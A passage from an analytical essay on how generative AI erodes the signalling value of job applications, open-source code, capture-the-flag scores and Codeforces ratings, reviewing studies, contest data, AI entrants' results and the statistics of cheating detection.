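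The link to job completion weakened more than the premium did. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.6-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star completion, holding the worker's reputation, bid and country constant. Afterwards the figure was 0.25 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The later sample was smaller (1,659 hired workers against 8,185), so a weak relationship may remain, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out one as strong as before. Effort still predicted good reviews almost as well as it had earlier, so applicants still differed in ways that mattered to employers, but employers had lost one way of detecting those differences.

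The site's AI tool accounts for part of this. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer had lower scores on average. Among the other proposals, those that took longer still tended to have higher scores, but employers couldn't tell which proposals were written with the tool. Applicants used the tool for about 14% of applications in the later period. Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe how many more were written with ChatGPT or similar products.

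Employers still paid a premium of nearly $15 for tailored proposals, even though tailoring no longer predicted a good result. They may have been slow to update their beliefs, since the score's effect on hiring began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further after the site introduced its tool. Freelancers who tailor their proposals may also have qualities that employers value but star ratings don't measure, such as asking fewer questions.

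This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have paid less attention to each proposal even if proposals were just as informative. The estimates above reduce this problem by including only applications that employers probably looked at, judging from their clicks. Reduced attention also can't easily explain why proposals stopped predicting good work.

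### The simulated loss of all signalling

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with bids but no proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

These figures come from a simulation based on pre-AI estimates, not from measuring what AI did to hiring. The simulation removes a signal that in reality kept more than half of its premium. It also leaves out everything else that AI may have changed, such as how productive freelancers are or which jobs employers post.

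The simulated shift is large because employers had little information about ability other than proposals. Reputation, country and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Without proposals, employers chose largely on price, and abler workers tended to be somewhat more expensive (the correlation between ability and the cost of doing the job was 0.19). The chance of being hired fell most, by 24%, for the able workers with the highest costs.

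Despite these shifts, the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers gained slightly because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired. As in Spence's example, losing a signal can change how gains are divided without much loss to employers.

Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and effort, assuming that abler workers find effort easier, rather than measuring it separately with, for instance, a coding test. Because the simulation assumes Spence's critical condition, it can't provide evidence for it. The link between effort and five-star reviews is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model.

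### A second study of the same website

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares Freelancer.com workers who had access to the AI tool with those who did not. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in outcomes for each group and subtracts one from the other, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. The data cover eight months and 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. The study measures tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post.

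Access to the tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations across everyone who had it, while using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier proposals were the least tailored gained the most, and the best writers gained 27% less than they did. In Spence's terms, the tool lowered signalling costs and also narrowed the gap in costs between workers, which damages the signal more.

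The effect on employers' decisions is less certain. Access raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points from a base of about 7%. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect faded after two months. The data on job offers were too noisy to show whether access helped.

Across the whole market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after the tool's launch, and the correlation between tailoring and offers fell by 79%. Unlike the estimates of the effect of access to the tool, these figures are before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the tool launched, so the fall can't be attributed to the tool alone. This matters little for the question of whether AI in general made proposals less useful, because GPT-4 could write proposals too.

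Cui and colleagues and Galdin and Silbert both found, using different measures, that tailoring came to count for less. Both studies used the same website, so they don't show that the result holds elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, but this need not conflict with the harm that Galdin and Silbert report. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the number of jobs filled falls by only 1.5% even with no signalling at all. Most of the simulated harm comes from employers choosing the wrong people, which a count of filled jobs doesn't measure.

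Employers also relied more on workers' past reviews, which AI couldn't write for them. The correlation between review scores and callbacks rose by 5%. Cui and colleagues worry that this favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from people who had never been hired on the site also rose, from about 13% to 21%.

### Cover letters to large companies

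Freelance proposals are short, averaging 89 words before ChatGPT, and the jobs are small. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied full cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo in *Labor Market Signals*, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in 2026. In spring 2024 they gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a letter, and randomly chose who could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

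Letters that students wrote with ChatGPT scored more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained the most. But the recruiters were no more likely to say they would invite these students to an interview. ChatGPT had improved standard parts of the letter, such as the introduction, while recruiters cared mainly about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked it for help with the motivation section, but this had little effect. ChatGPT reduced grammatical errors by 39% but also made the letters harder to read by using longer words.

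This seems to conflict with the results from Freelancer.com, where AI improved the part of a proposal that employers had been paying for. The results probably differ because the writer needs to know different things. A freelancer can tailor a proposal mostly by responding to the job post, which the site's tool gets as input. A convincing account of why someone wants to work at Philips depends on facts about that person, which ChatGPT didn't have unless the student supplied them. The students also used GPT-3.5, an old model even then, so recruiters' indifference may not extend to letters written with current models. An experiment with 137 people could also easily miss an effect as small as the one on callbacks.

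In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 recruiters to assess some of the same letters. Recruiters who didn't know which letters involved AI guessed no better than chance. Those who knew rated the average letter no differently, but gave higher ratings to the best letters if the applicant had written them without AI. A good letter apparently still impresses recruiters if they know how the applicant produced it. The researchers put their results into a model of the job market and estimated an efficiency loss of up to 0.8%. That is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, but the two models are too different for the match to mean much.

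### Open-source code as a signal

Among hiring studies, Shiwei Ye's *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (2025) is the most closely related to code counts as a metric. Ye looked at open-source projects that American public companies publish on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. Contributions to these projects are public, so programmers can use them to impress future employers. In June 2022, GitHub launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant that worked better in programming languages with more code in its training data. Ye compared the quarter of programmers whose usual languages gained the most from AI with the other three-quarters, before and after the launch.

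Coding activity rose by about 9% more among senior programmers (those with above-median time on GitHub) than among juniors, even though AI helps the least experienced programmers most in many other studies. Juniors moved towards more original projects. Ye's explanation is that code had become weaker evidence of ability, so people who still had to prove themselves switched to work that AI couldn't do as easily. Seniors already had a track record and could benefit from the higher productivity without switching.

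Senior programmers may also just have been better at using Copilot, but that explanation fits the job moves Ye matched from LinkedIn less well. Juniors with high exposure to AI became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative tended to get more senior positions, while those who mainly wrote code tended to get less senior ones. Ye found no such effect for moves within a company, where managers already know how good their employees are. One would expect this pattern if outside employers had begun to give less weight to code and more to originality.

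Ye infers the loss of signalling value only indirectly, from how people behaved and where they moved, whereas Galdin and Silbert could check whether proposals still predicted good work. In 2022, Copilot mostly suggested short pieces of code while a person typed, but an agent that can build an entire project may also weaken the signal that juniors turned to.

Ye's findings are also a reason for caution when using commit counts to measure AI's effect on productivity. If juniors make fewer commits because commits no longer impress employers, a flat count doesn't mean that AI failed to help them, since they may be spending the time they saved on something else.

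### How far a cover letter resembles a contest rating

Cover letters and contest ratings share the main features of Spence's model. People use both to infer something they can't see, both used to take effort, and AI can now supply much of that effort without the reader noticing. But before AI, the gap in effort between more and less able people was much larger for ratings. Almost any freelancer could have written a tailored proposal by spending another minute or two on it, while many contestants couldn't solve a hard Codeforces problem in two hours however hard they tried. A correct solution therefore separated them from the able almost perfectly. This probably made a rating much stronger evidence than a cover letter, so it can lose more of its value as evidence on any problem that AI can solve alone.

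A rating is also harder to fake quickly than a freelancer's proposal. One AI-written proposal can win a job, but a rating builds up over many rounds, so one AI-assisted result changes it only a little. This protection disappears if someone uses AI in every round. Ratings earned before AI could solve the problems remain good evidence of what people could do at the time. Recruiters may come to rely on these older results, as Freelancer.com's employers did on reviews, which would put new contestants at a disadvantage.

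Contests can also forbid AI, which Freelancer.com had no reason to do. In Spence's model, a ban adds an expected penalty to the cost of using AI. Suppose AI has cut both costs to a tenth and the required level is still 75. If organisers catch one cheat in ten and impose a penalty worth 1,000, the expected penalty is 100. Cheating then costs the able 107.5 and the others 115, both more than the prize. An able contestant can still reach the level unaided for 75, so the signal works again. If organisers catch only one cheat in a hundred, the expected penalty is 10, and everyone does better by cheating. Recruiters' inability to spot AI-assisted letters suggests that cheating may be hard to detect, but a contest organiser can collect much more evidence than a finished text, such as timestamps or a screen recording.

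Recruiters who use ratings will probably also be slower than employers who hire freelancers to notice that something has changed. Employers who hire freelancers see the finished job within days or weeks, yet they were still paying more than half the old premium over a year after ChatGPT's release. A company that hires a graduate partly for a high rating may need many months to judge the person, and it may never check whether ratings predicted anything.

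Galdin suggests one remedy in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, which is to learn about a person sooner by hiring them for the first 10% of a job before offering them the rest. This suits an employer who wants a working website and doesn't mind whether AI helped build it, but it wouldn't by itself show how skilled the person is without AI.

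## Six years of scores in a student hacking competition

Kearns and colleagues used records of when each team solved each challenge to compare the picoCTF competitions from 2021 to 2026. The 2026 competition had 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams, who solved challenges 116,127 times in ten days. About 30% of the participants were in middle or high school.

The comparison focuses on the challenges the organisers rated hard and the teams that finished 6th to 50th. In a normal year, these teams solve most but not all of the hard challenges.

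| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Leading teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The competition ran for 14 days each year until 2024 and for 10 days after that. The points gap for 2022 isn't comparable with those for other years because the organisers expanded the set of challenges that year.

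Kearns and colleagues date the start of the change to 2023, when contestants began to solve more of the hard challenges on the first day, but the table shows little sign of a change before 2026. The teams ranked 6 to 50 solved 92% of the hard challenges in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and a smaller share in each of the next three years. The rise from 81% to 100% in 2026 is also slightly smaller than the rise from 71% to 92% in 2022. The solve rate alone is therefore weak evidence that something unusual happened in 2026.

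The solve times are stronger evidence. Kearns and colleagues recorded how long after the competition opened somebody first solved each hard challenge. The median was about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025, and 5 minutes in 2026. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2026. One team finished the whole competition in under eight hours. The top fifty teams made 99% of their solves in the first half of the competition, compared with 88% in 2021, even though that half had shrunk from seven days to five.

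A first solve depends only on the fastest team, so a few teams with good automation could have lowered the median by themselves. Other figures suggest that the change extended well beyond the top teams. The average solve rate for hard challenges across the field rose from between 5% and 7% to more than 18%. Half of the American middle and high school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about a fifth the year before. Nearly half of active first-time entrants solved a hard challenge, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years, and nearly a quarter solved three or more, compared with 6% in 2021.

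### From problems solved to speed

A challenge helps to rank two teams by points only if exactly one of them solves it. A challenge that a share p of the teams solves therefore separates a random pair of teams with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 41% if 71% of teams solve the challenge, 31% if 81% do, and zero if they all do, so in 2026 only time could separate the top fifty. An organiser who wants to rank the leaders by points needs some challenges that a good share of them will fail.

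Speed can still be evidence of skill when people work without AI. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a March 2025 contest that their organisation, Palisade Research, held with Hack The Box for human teams and AI agents. They asked the fastest human teams how they had kept pace with the agents, and the players credited long experience, which had made the standard techniques familiar.

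At the 2026 competition of BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, 16 teams solved every challenge, whereas in 2025 only the winners had come close. The security firm Include Security reported that the top ten teams had automated the entire process. Their software watched for new challenges, started several agents on each and submitted the flag as soon as one found it. The firm's own competitor started agents by hand and solved nearly everything, but was too slow to reach the top ten. To finish faster than the automated teams, a team needed more agents, better agents and faster computers, all of which cost money.

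A late start can also lower a competitor's rank, regardless of ability. Anthropic entered its model Claude in the March 2025 contest, where it solved 19 of the 20 challenges and came 30th. The researcher in charge had started it 32 minutes late because he was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

### Whether AI explains the picoCTF scores

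Kearns and colleagues didn't observe how contestants solved the challenges, but they have evidence that some used AI agents in 2026. The logs contain automated scans and wrong flags that arrived faster than a person could have typed them. Some contestants also wrote in to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found fake flags on other websites and submitted them without checking. This evidence doesn't show how many of the top fifty teams used agents. The case for AI as the main cause depends on ruling out easier problems, leaked answers and stronger entrants.

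Kearns and colleagues say the problems did not get easier, and that types of weakness that once took days to exploit now took minutes. But this is the organisers' judgement of their own problems. A better check would be to give both years' challenges to people working without AI. Some of the new challenges labelled "hard" may also have been easier than that label usually implies. In a new blockchain track, contestants solved the two hard challenges 1,972 times and the two medium ones 2,488 times. Kearns and colleagues think the hard ones attracted people who already knew the subject, but difficulty ratings that were too high or help from AI could also explain the numbers.

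The BSidesSF result is a better reason to doubt that easier problems were the main cause. Different organisers wrote those challenges, yet the number of perfect scores jumped in the same year, and Include Security's competitor didn't think the challenges had become much easier.

Leaked answers are easier to rule out as an explanation. In earlier years, a leak led to a delayed burst of solves among lower-ranked contestants. In 2026 the fast solves came from top-ranked contestants and began as soon as the competition opened. Contestants also can't leak an answer before one of them has found it, so that kind of leak can't explain why the first solves came sooner. For a leak to explain the 2026 pattern, somebody would have had to obtain the answers before the opening and pass them to most of the leading teams.

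Kearns and colleagues' argument that stronger entrants don't explain the change is the weakest of the three. They say that a more talented field would have improved uniformly, but newcomers did much better while returning contestants improved less. However, they measured the returners' improvement relative to the field, so an influx of strong newcomers would push returners down the rankings and produce the same pattern. The suddenness of the change is better evidence against this explanation. The share of newcomers who solved a hard challenge was almost the same in 2021, 2023 and 2024, then more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. It is hard to see why new students' talent would change that much in a year.

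The field may also have shrunk. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams in 2026, but Anthropic, which entered Claude in picoCTF in 2025, reports 10,460 teams that year, of which 6,533 solved at least one challenge. The two sources may define a team differently. But if active teams fell from 6,533 to 2,978, and the missing teams never solved hard challenges, the average solve rate would have more than doubled without anybody getting better. That could account for much of the rise from 5–7% to 18%. A smaller field can't explain the perfect scores of the top fifty or the faster first solves, because neither depends on how many weak teams take part. The evidence of AI's effect is therefore much stronger at the top of the scoreboard than across the whole field.

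Claude's result in 2025 also fits this explanation. It solved 32 of the 41 challenges and came 297th, ahead of 97% of the teams but well outside the top fifty. In the floor model described earlier, in which contestants submit either their own work or the machine's, the leading teams would still be ranked by their own skill if the machine performed at that level. A year later, better AI models could plausibly have reached the maximum score.

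Teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark competition could register accounts for AI agents, which provides some direct data on AI use. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier. But the registered agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags, too few to have halved the median by themselves. Contestants may also have used AI through their ordinary accounts. The challenges, the participants and their preparation had changed too, and these causes can't be separated using this data.

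### What returning contestants reveal about learning

The picoCTF result that seems most relevant to learning comes from people who competed in more than one year on the same account. Among 800 whose second competition came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, meaning they beat a larger share of the field than the first time. Among 3,824 whose second competition came after 2023, 41% did. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group may have relied on AI and so failed to develop the skill their scores were meant to measure, though they say the data can't confirm this.

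A percentile, like a Codeforces rating, depends on how everyone else performs, so it can fall while a person improves. A competitor from Include Security, playing alone, came 5th at BSidesSF in 2025 and estimates that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

If both groups of returners learned the same amount, the field would have had to rise by roughly 1.23 standard deviations more in the later period to explain the whole difference between them. The unit here is the standard deviation of returners' gains in skill, which I assume are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. I also assume that a returner's percentile improves whenever their gain exceeds the rise in the field. If 84% improve, the average gain exceeds the rise by about 1.0 standard deviations, and if 41% improve, it falls short by about 0.23. Kearns and colleagues accept that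 the rising field explains part of the difference and judge that it can't explain all of it, but they give no calculation to support this. A rise of that size is possible for people who returned in 2026, given the sudden improvement in newcomers' scores. It is less plausible for those who returned in 2024 or 2025, when scores had changed much less.

The two groups also contain different people, and Kearns and colleagues think the later one is probably broader and less specialised. Everyone in the earlier group competed in 2021 and again in 2022, so the 84% comes from a single pair of years. The organisers also expanded the beginner track in 2022, which raised newcomers' results so much that Kearns and colleagues set that year aside when describing newcomers. That makes 2022 a poor choice as the only baseline for returners.

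Even with comparable groups, a contest score couldn't measure how much people had learned if they might have used AI. A returning competitor could have risen in the rankings by relying on AI without learning anything, or learned a great deal without it and still dropped. Measuring learning would require giving the same people comparable problems in both years and watching them work without AI.

### How AI entrants did in 2025

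Developers also entered AI systems in competitions openly. These entries are better evidence of what AI could do at the time than the scores of people who may or may not have used it. Most of the 2025 results come from Anthropic and from *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which develops an agent called CAI.

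| Competition | Entrant | Challenges solved | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, March 2025 | Claude | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans (Hack The Box), March 2025 | CAI | 19 of 20 | 20th of 403 |
| Cyber Apocalypse (Hack The Box), March 2025 | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859th of 8,129 |
| PlaidCTF, April 2025 | Claude | 0 | – |
| DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Claude | 0 | – |
| Airbnb's invitational, June 2025 | Claude | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
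| Dragos, October 2025 | CAI | 32 of 34 | 6th of more than 1,000 |

Accounts of the AI vs. Humans contest disagree about how many teams took part. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports 403 human teams competing against the AI agents, and Kearns and colleagues repeat this figure. But Petrov and Volkov, who co-organised the contest, count 403 registered teams in total, including the AI teams. Only 158 of these solved at least one challenge, 152 of them human and 6 AI. The totals from Anthropic (161) and from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (163) are close to 158, so they probably exclude most of the inactive teams. CAI's 20th place was therefore in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those 158.

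The two accounts also differ on the number of AI entries. Petrov and Volkov list seven agents, four of which solved 19 challenges, while Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19. The simplest explanation is that Petrov and Volkov's list leaves out one entry. In both accounts, the agents all failed the same challenge, and the best placed just behind the 19 human teams that solved every challenge.

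The contest suited the agents because the organisers used only cryptography and reverse-engineering problems that contestants could solve on their own computers. The organisers had expected AI to solve about half of them. A week later, about two-thirds of the challenges at Cyber Apocalypse required contact with other machines. A Palisade entry that had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest solved 5 of 62 in this one, because its software wasn't designed to contact other machines. CAI solved 20, although its developers ran it for only three hours of the several-day contest. A low score for an AI entrant can therefore reflect how people set it up or how long they ran it, as well as what the underlying model could do.

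Claude's results at Airbnb's competition show the limits of its hacking ability in mid-2025. It solved 13 of the 30 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days. At PlaidCTF, one of the harder competitions, it solved nothing, but about 70% of the teams also solved nothing.

CAI's final places don't support the much stronger conclusion that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues draw from its results, that Jeopardy-style competitions had become "a solved game" for well-engineered agents. CAI's only overall first place was at NeuroGrid, Hack The Box's November 2025 contest, in a ranking of 155 AI teams. The best human-only team there solved more challenges than any of the AI teams.

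At the Dragos competition on industrial control systems, CAI was briefly first after seven hours and finished sixth. Its developers stopped it halfway through the 48-hour event, when it had already gone more than three hours without scoring. They also report that it gained its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of five leading human teams, and Kearns and colleagues cite this figure. One slow team pulled that average down. Without that team, CAI's advantage is 18%, and over the fastest human team it is only 3%, or about ten minutes. The slow team finished with 19,900 points, ahead of CAI's 18,900. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) also mentions minor human intervention to guide CAI.

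Alias Robotics has published more dramatic speed comparisons. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* that CAI was about 800 times as fast as people on very easy challenges but took about one and a half times as long as people did on the hardest ones. However, the human times total almost ten days for the very easy challenges and about three hours for the hardest, so they can't be a consistent measure of how long people worked. The finding that CAI's advantage disappeared on harder problems is still consistent with its contest results.

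### Results from 2026

In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, claw-stack reports that the AI team it developed ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of the 44 challenges and came 20th of 362. The best agents solved a similar share in the AI vs. Humans contest a year earlier, but BearcatCTF's challenges, unlike that contest's, were not chosen to suit AI.

AI did less well at defending live systems. In April 2026, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents in the final of America's National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students protect a network from professional hackers. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says the team came seventh of eleven. The comparison with the students isn't exact, because two of the attackers concentrated on the AI team while their colleagues attacked the student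 teams. Those two also relied heavily on Claude.

In July 2026, an AI entrant competed for the first time in the final of Codegate, an international competition in Seoul, and came 18th in the general division. In the Korean news report *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 유 (2026) takes this as a sign that people still have better strategy and judgement, but also credits the winners' success to how they combined several AI models. The ranking therefore compares AI alone with people using AI, and is little evidence of how AI compares with unassisted people. Claude's 297th place at picoCTF in 2025 was closer to that comparison, because far fewer contestants probably had such capable help.

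These placings may also be out of date. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, so the result doesn't rank the models against human teams, but it makes it likely that an entrant using them would do better than the AI entrants that competed in April and July.

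## Logs, interviews and surveys from programming contests

The picoCTF records contain solve times but very little about how contestants found their answers. Pan and colleagues combined four years of logs from Codeforces programming contests with interviews and a survey, so we can compare what people say about AI use with what happened in the contests.

### When contest problems became automatable

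In 2024, an OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading programming contest for school students. A year later, OpenAI's system finished behind only five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). In September 2025, the company's AI solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the university equivalent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The best human team solved 11, according to the contest scoreboard (ICPC, 2025).

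The best humans fell further behind in 2026. In July, OpenAI entered a system in the finals of the Japanese contest site AtCoder. It solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). In August, Nvidia researchers ran a system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had the same time and submission limits as the students, but that the organisers did not supervise the run. The system used up to 760 graphics processors.

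Hardly anyone who enters an ordinary Codeforces round has that much computing power, so ratings depend more on which models contestants can get cheaply. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models on recent contest problems, collected before any solutions appeared online. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating of 2116, in the top 1.5% of contestants, at a cost of about ten cents a problem. It solved 83% of the easy problems, just over half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones (rated above 3000). By spring 2025, all but the strongest contestants could have improved their results with a cheap model.

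### Removals from Codeforces rounds

Pan and colleagues collected the logs of 336 rated Codeforces rounds from 2022 to 2025, which contain 4.8 million participations and 64 million submissions. When Codeforces decides that a contestant has cheated, it can invalidate their submissions and remove them from the standings. The site divides many of its rounds by rating, with the strongest contestants in Division 1 and beginners in Division 4. It removed about 2–3% of participants in Divisions 3 and 4, about 1.8% in Division 2 and 0.18% in Division 1.

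Codeforces announced a rule about AI on 14 September 2024. Pan and colleagues found no jump in removals afterwards, and the rates in Divisions 2 and 3 fell slightly.

It would be a mistake to conclude that about 2% of contestants use AI, or that AI use didn't grow. Leaving aside people whom the site removes by mistake,

share removed = share who cheat × share of cheats who are caught

A removal rate of 1.8% could mean that 2% of contestants cheat and the site catches 90% of them, or that 18% cheat and it catches 10%. A constant rate could mean that cheating stayed the same, or that it doubled while cheats became half as likely to be caught. The removals also include cheating without AI, such as copying a friend's solution. If AI replaced some of that, AI use could have grown without changing the total.

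The low rate in Division 1 is just as ambiguous. Strong contestants may cheat less, and until 2025 they also had less to gain, since models couldn't solve the hardest problems. But cheating at that level may be harder to catch. The people who run other contest sites told Pan and colleagues that they use specialised detectors mainly for beginners' contests and rely on plagiarism checks and manual review for more advanced ones. Pan and colleagues could not interview anyone who runs Codeforces, so nobody has confirmed that it works the same way.

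### Changes in programming language and timing

Pan and colleagues looked for AI use that the site had missed by examining two habits that might change when people rely on automation. One was the choice of programming language. Most contestants write in C++, which runs fast, but the share of accepted solutions written in Python rose markedly across the divisions after the rule.

The other was the regularity of solve times. Pan and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the intervals between accepted solutions for everyone who had at least three in a round. A value near zero means the solutions arrived at almost equal intervals. The number of contestants with a value below 0.2 grew sharply in Divisions 2 and 4 and in the site's educational rounds. Tens of thousands had a value below 0.05.

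Pan and colleagues say that these patterns are consistent with scripted or AI-assisted work becoming more common but don't prove that any particular person cheated. The patterns are also poor evidence of how many people cheated. Python is popular with beginners, and contestants who study with AI between rounds, which is allowed, may pick up Python from its examples. Models can also write C++, so the Python share would not reflect many AI-assisted solutions.

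The timing measure also has a statistical problem, because three solutions have only two intervals between them, and two intervals are often similar by chance. If someone solved problems at random moments, the coefficient would fall below 0.05 about 4–5% of the time. Among half a million such participations, that would produce roughly 20,000 extreme cases without any automation. The growth in these cases is more informative than their number, but it could come partly from more people taking part or more people solving three problems.

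The removal rates therefore miss some AI use, and the changes in language and timing include some honest behaviour, both in unknown amounts. A proper estimate would need a sample of contestants whose AI use had been independently verified, for example by watching them work.

### What contestants and organisers say

Pan and colleagues interviewed 37 people between May and August 2025, including contestants, problem setters, coaches and "stewards", who run contest sites or volunteer to police them. They also surveyed 207 contestants: 89% agreed that using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating, and 88% said they were willing to follow the organisers' rules. Only 61% trusted organisers to enforce the rules fairly, and about half were satisfied with how organisers were handling the problem.

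Some of the other 39% chose the neutral answer, and others may worry about organisers punishing innocent people, so they don't necessarily believe that most cheats go free. Still, the gap matters for anyone who relies on ratings. A rule that nearly everyone supports can keep most contestants honest even if enforcement is weak, but a minority who cheat can badly distort ratings. A survey of volunteers is unlikely to reach many of that minority or get honest answers from them.

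One interviewee had denounced AI-assisted cheating, but a volunteer-run detection system later flagged the same person for it. The interviewee denied using a language model but admitted to taking ideas from classmates during a round in a school computer lab. They called the label "unlucky but reasonable" and opened a new account instead of appealing.

This case is also relevant to how often organisers punish people wrongly. A steward of another site gave Pan and colleagues summaries of ten recent contests, which showed only a handful of successful appeals among thousands of punishments. Pan and colleagues infer from this that wrongful punishment is extremely rare, but the appeal figures omit anyone who is wrongly accused and opens a new account instead of appealing.

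The stewards agreed that nobody can keep an online round completely free of cheating. One who co-ordinates beginners' contests had seen people rely on AI in thirty contests without a single automatic warning. Another could catch two hundred AI users in an evening, but they would return the following week with new accounts.

Detection is hard partly because each contestant submits so few solutions. A commenter under a post by the Codeforces co-ordinator Um_nik contrasts this with chess, where a single game has dozens of moves and evidence of computer help builds up quickly. Suppose 10% of contestants use a tool that always solves a certain problem, and the others each have a 50% chance of solving it. A correct solution then raises the probability that a contestant used the tool from 10% to only 18%, which is far too low to justify a penalty.

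Contestants also use AI legitimately. In the survey, 43% used it at least occasionally in their daily training, mostly for hints, explanations and help with debugging. Lower-rated contestants used it more and saw greater benefits. Much AI use is therefore not cheating, so general figures on AI use among programmers are a poor measure of cheating in contests.

### How assisted opponents lower an honest rating

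Undetected AI use also makes the ratings of honest contestants less accurate. Take a contestant rated 1900 who competes against others with the same rating. The Elo formula gives an expected score of 0.50. Now suppose that 10% of those opponents use AI and perform as if they were rated 2400. The honest contestant's expected score against them is

1 / (1 + 10^((2400 − 1900)/400)) ≈ 0.053

and the average over all opponents is

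0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.053 ≈ 0.455

The formula normally predicts a score of 0.455 for someone rated about 31 points below their opponents. The honest contestant therefore appears to be an 1869-rated player, despite being no less skilled than before. On Codeforces, the Candidate Master title begins at 1900, so this contestant would drop back to Expert.

| Share of opponents who use AI | Apparent loss if they perform at 2400 | Apparent loss if they perform at 3000 |
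|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 points | 7 points |
| 5% | 16 points | 17 points |
| 10% | 31 points | 35 points |
| 20% | 63 points | 70 points |

The number of people who use AI affects ratings far more than how good the AI is. A 1900-rated contestant already loses to a 2400-rated one about 95% of the time, so a stronger AI would add few losses. If the site recalculates ratings after it removes someone, only undetected users affect them. The exact changes would differ in a real Codeforces round, which ranks the whole field together.

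If the same people used AI in every round, honest contestants would eventually stop losing points, because the AI users' ratings would rise until the formula predicted their wins. If everyone started at 1900 and the total number of points stayed the same, ratings would settle at 1850 for honest contestants and 2350 for AI users. The ratings would then predict results correctly again, but a recruiter who compared an honest contestant's 1850 with an old rating of 1900 would wrongly infer a decline in skill. When banned users come back with new, lower-rated accounts, honest contestants start losing points again.

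### Global Round 29

A Codeforces round on 20 September 2025 showed that AI use can also change how honest people compete. More contestants solved G, a difficult number theory problem worth 4,500 points, than problem F, which was worth 3,000. SirOcylder (2025), in *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, complained that accounts that had struggled with other problems suddenly solved G.

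Contestants can see how many people have solved each problem, and many use this number as a proxy for difficulty when deciding what to try next. In this round it misled them. Um_nik, who co-ordinated the round, writes that many participants skipped F, and sometimes E, to try G because it looked like easy points. Um_nik considers this the worst effect of the cheating. One commenter reported skipping both problems because of the standings. Um_nik advises trusting the solve counts less, since a high count may reflect how easy a problem is for a language model.

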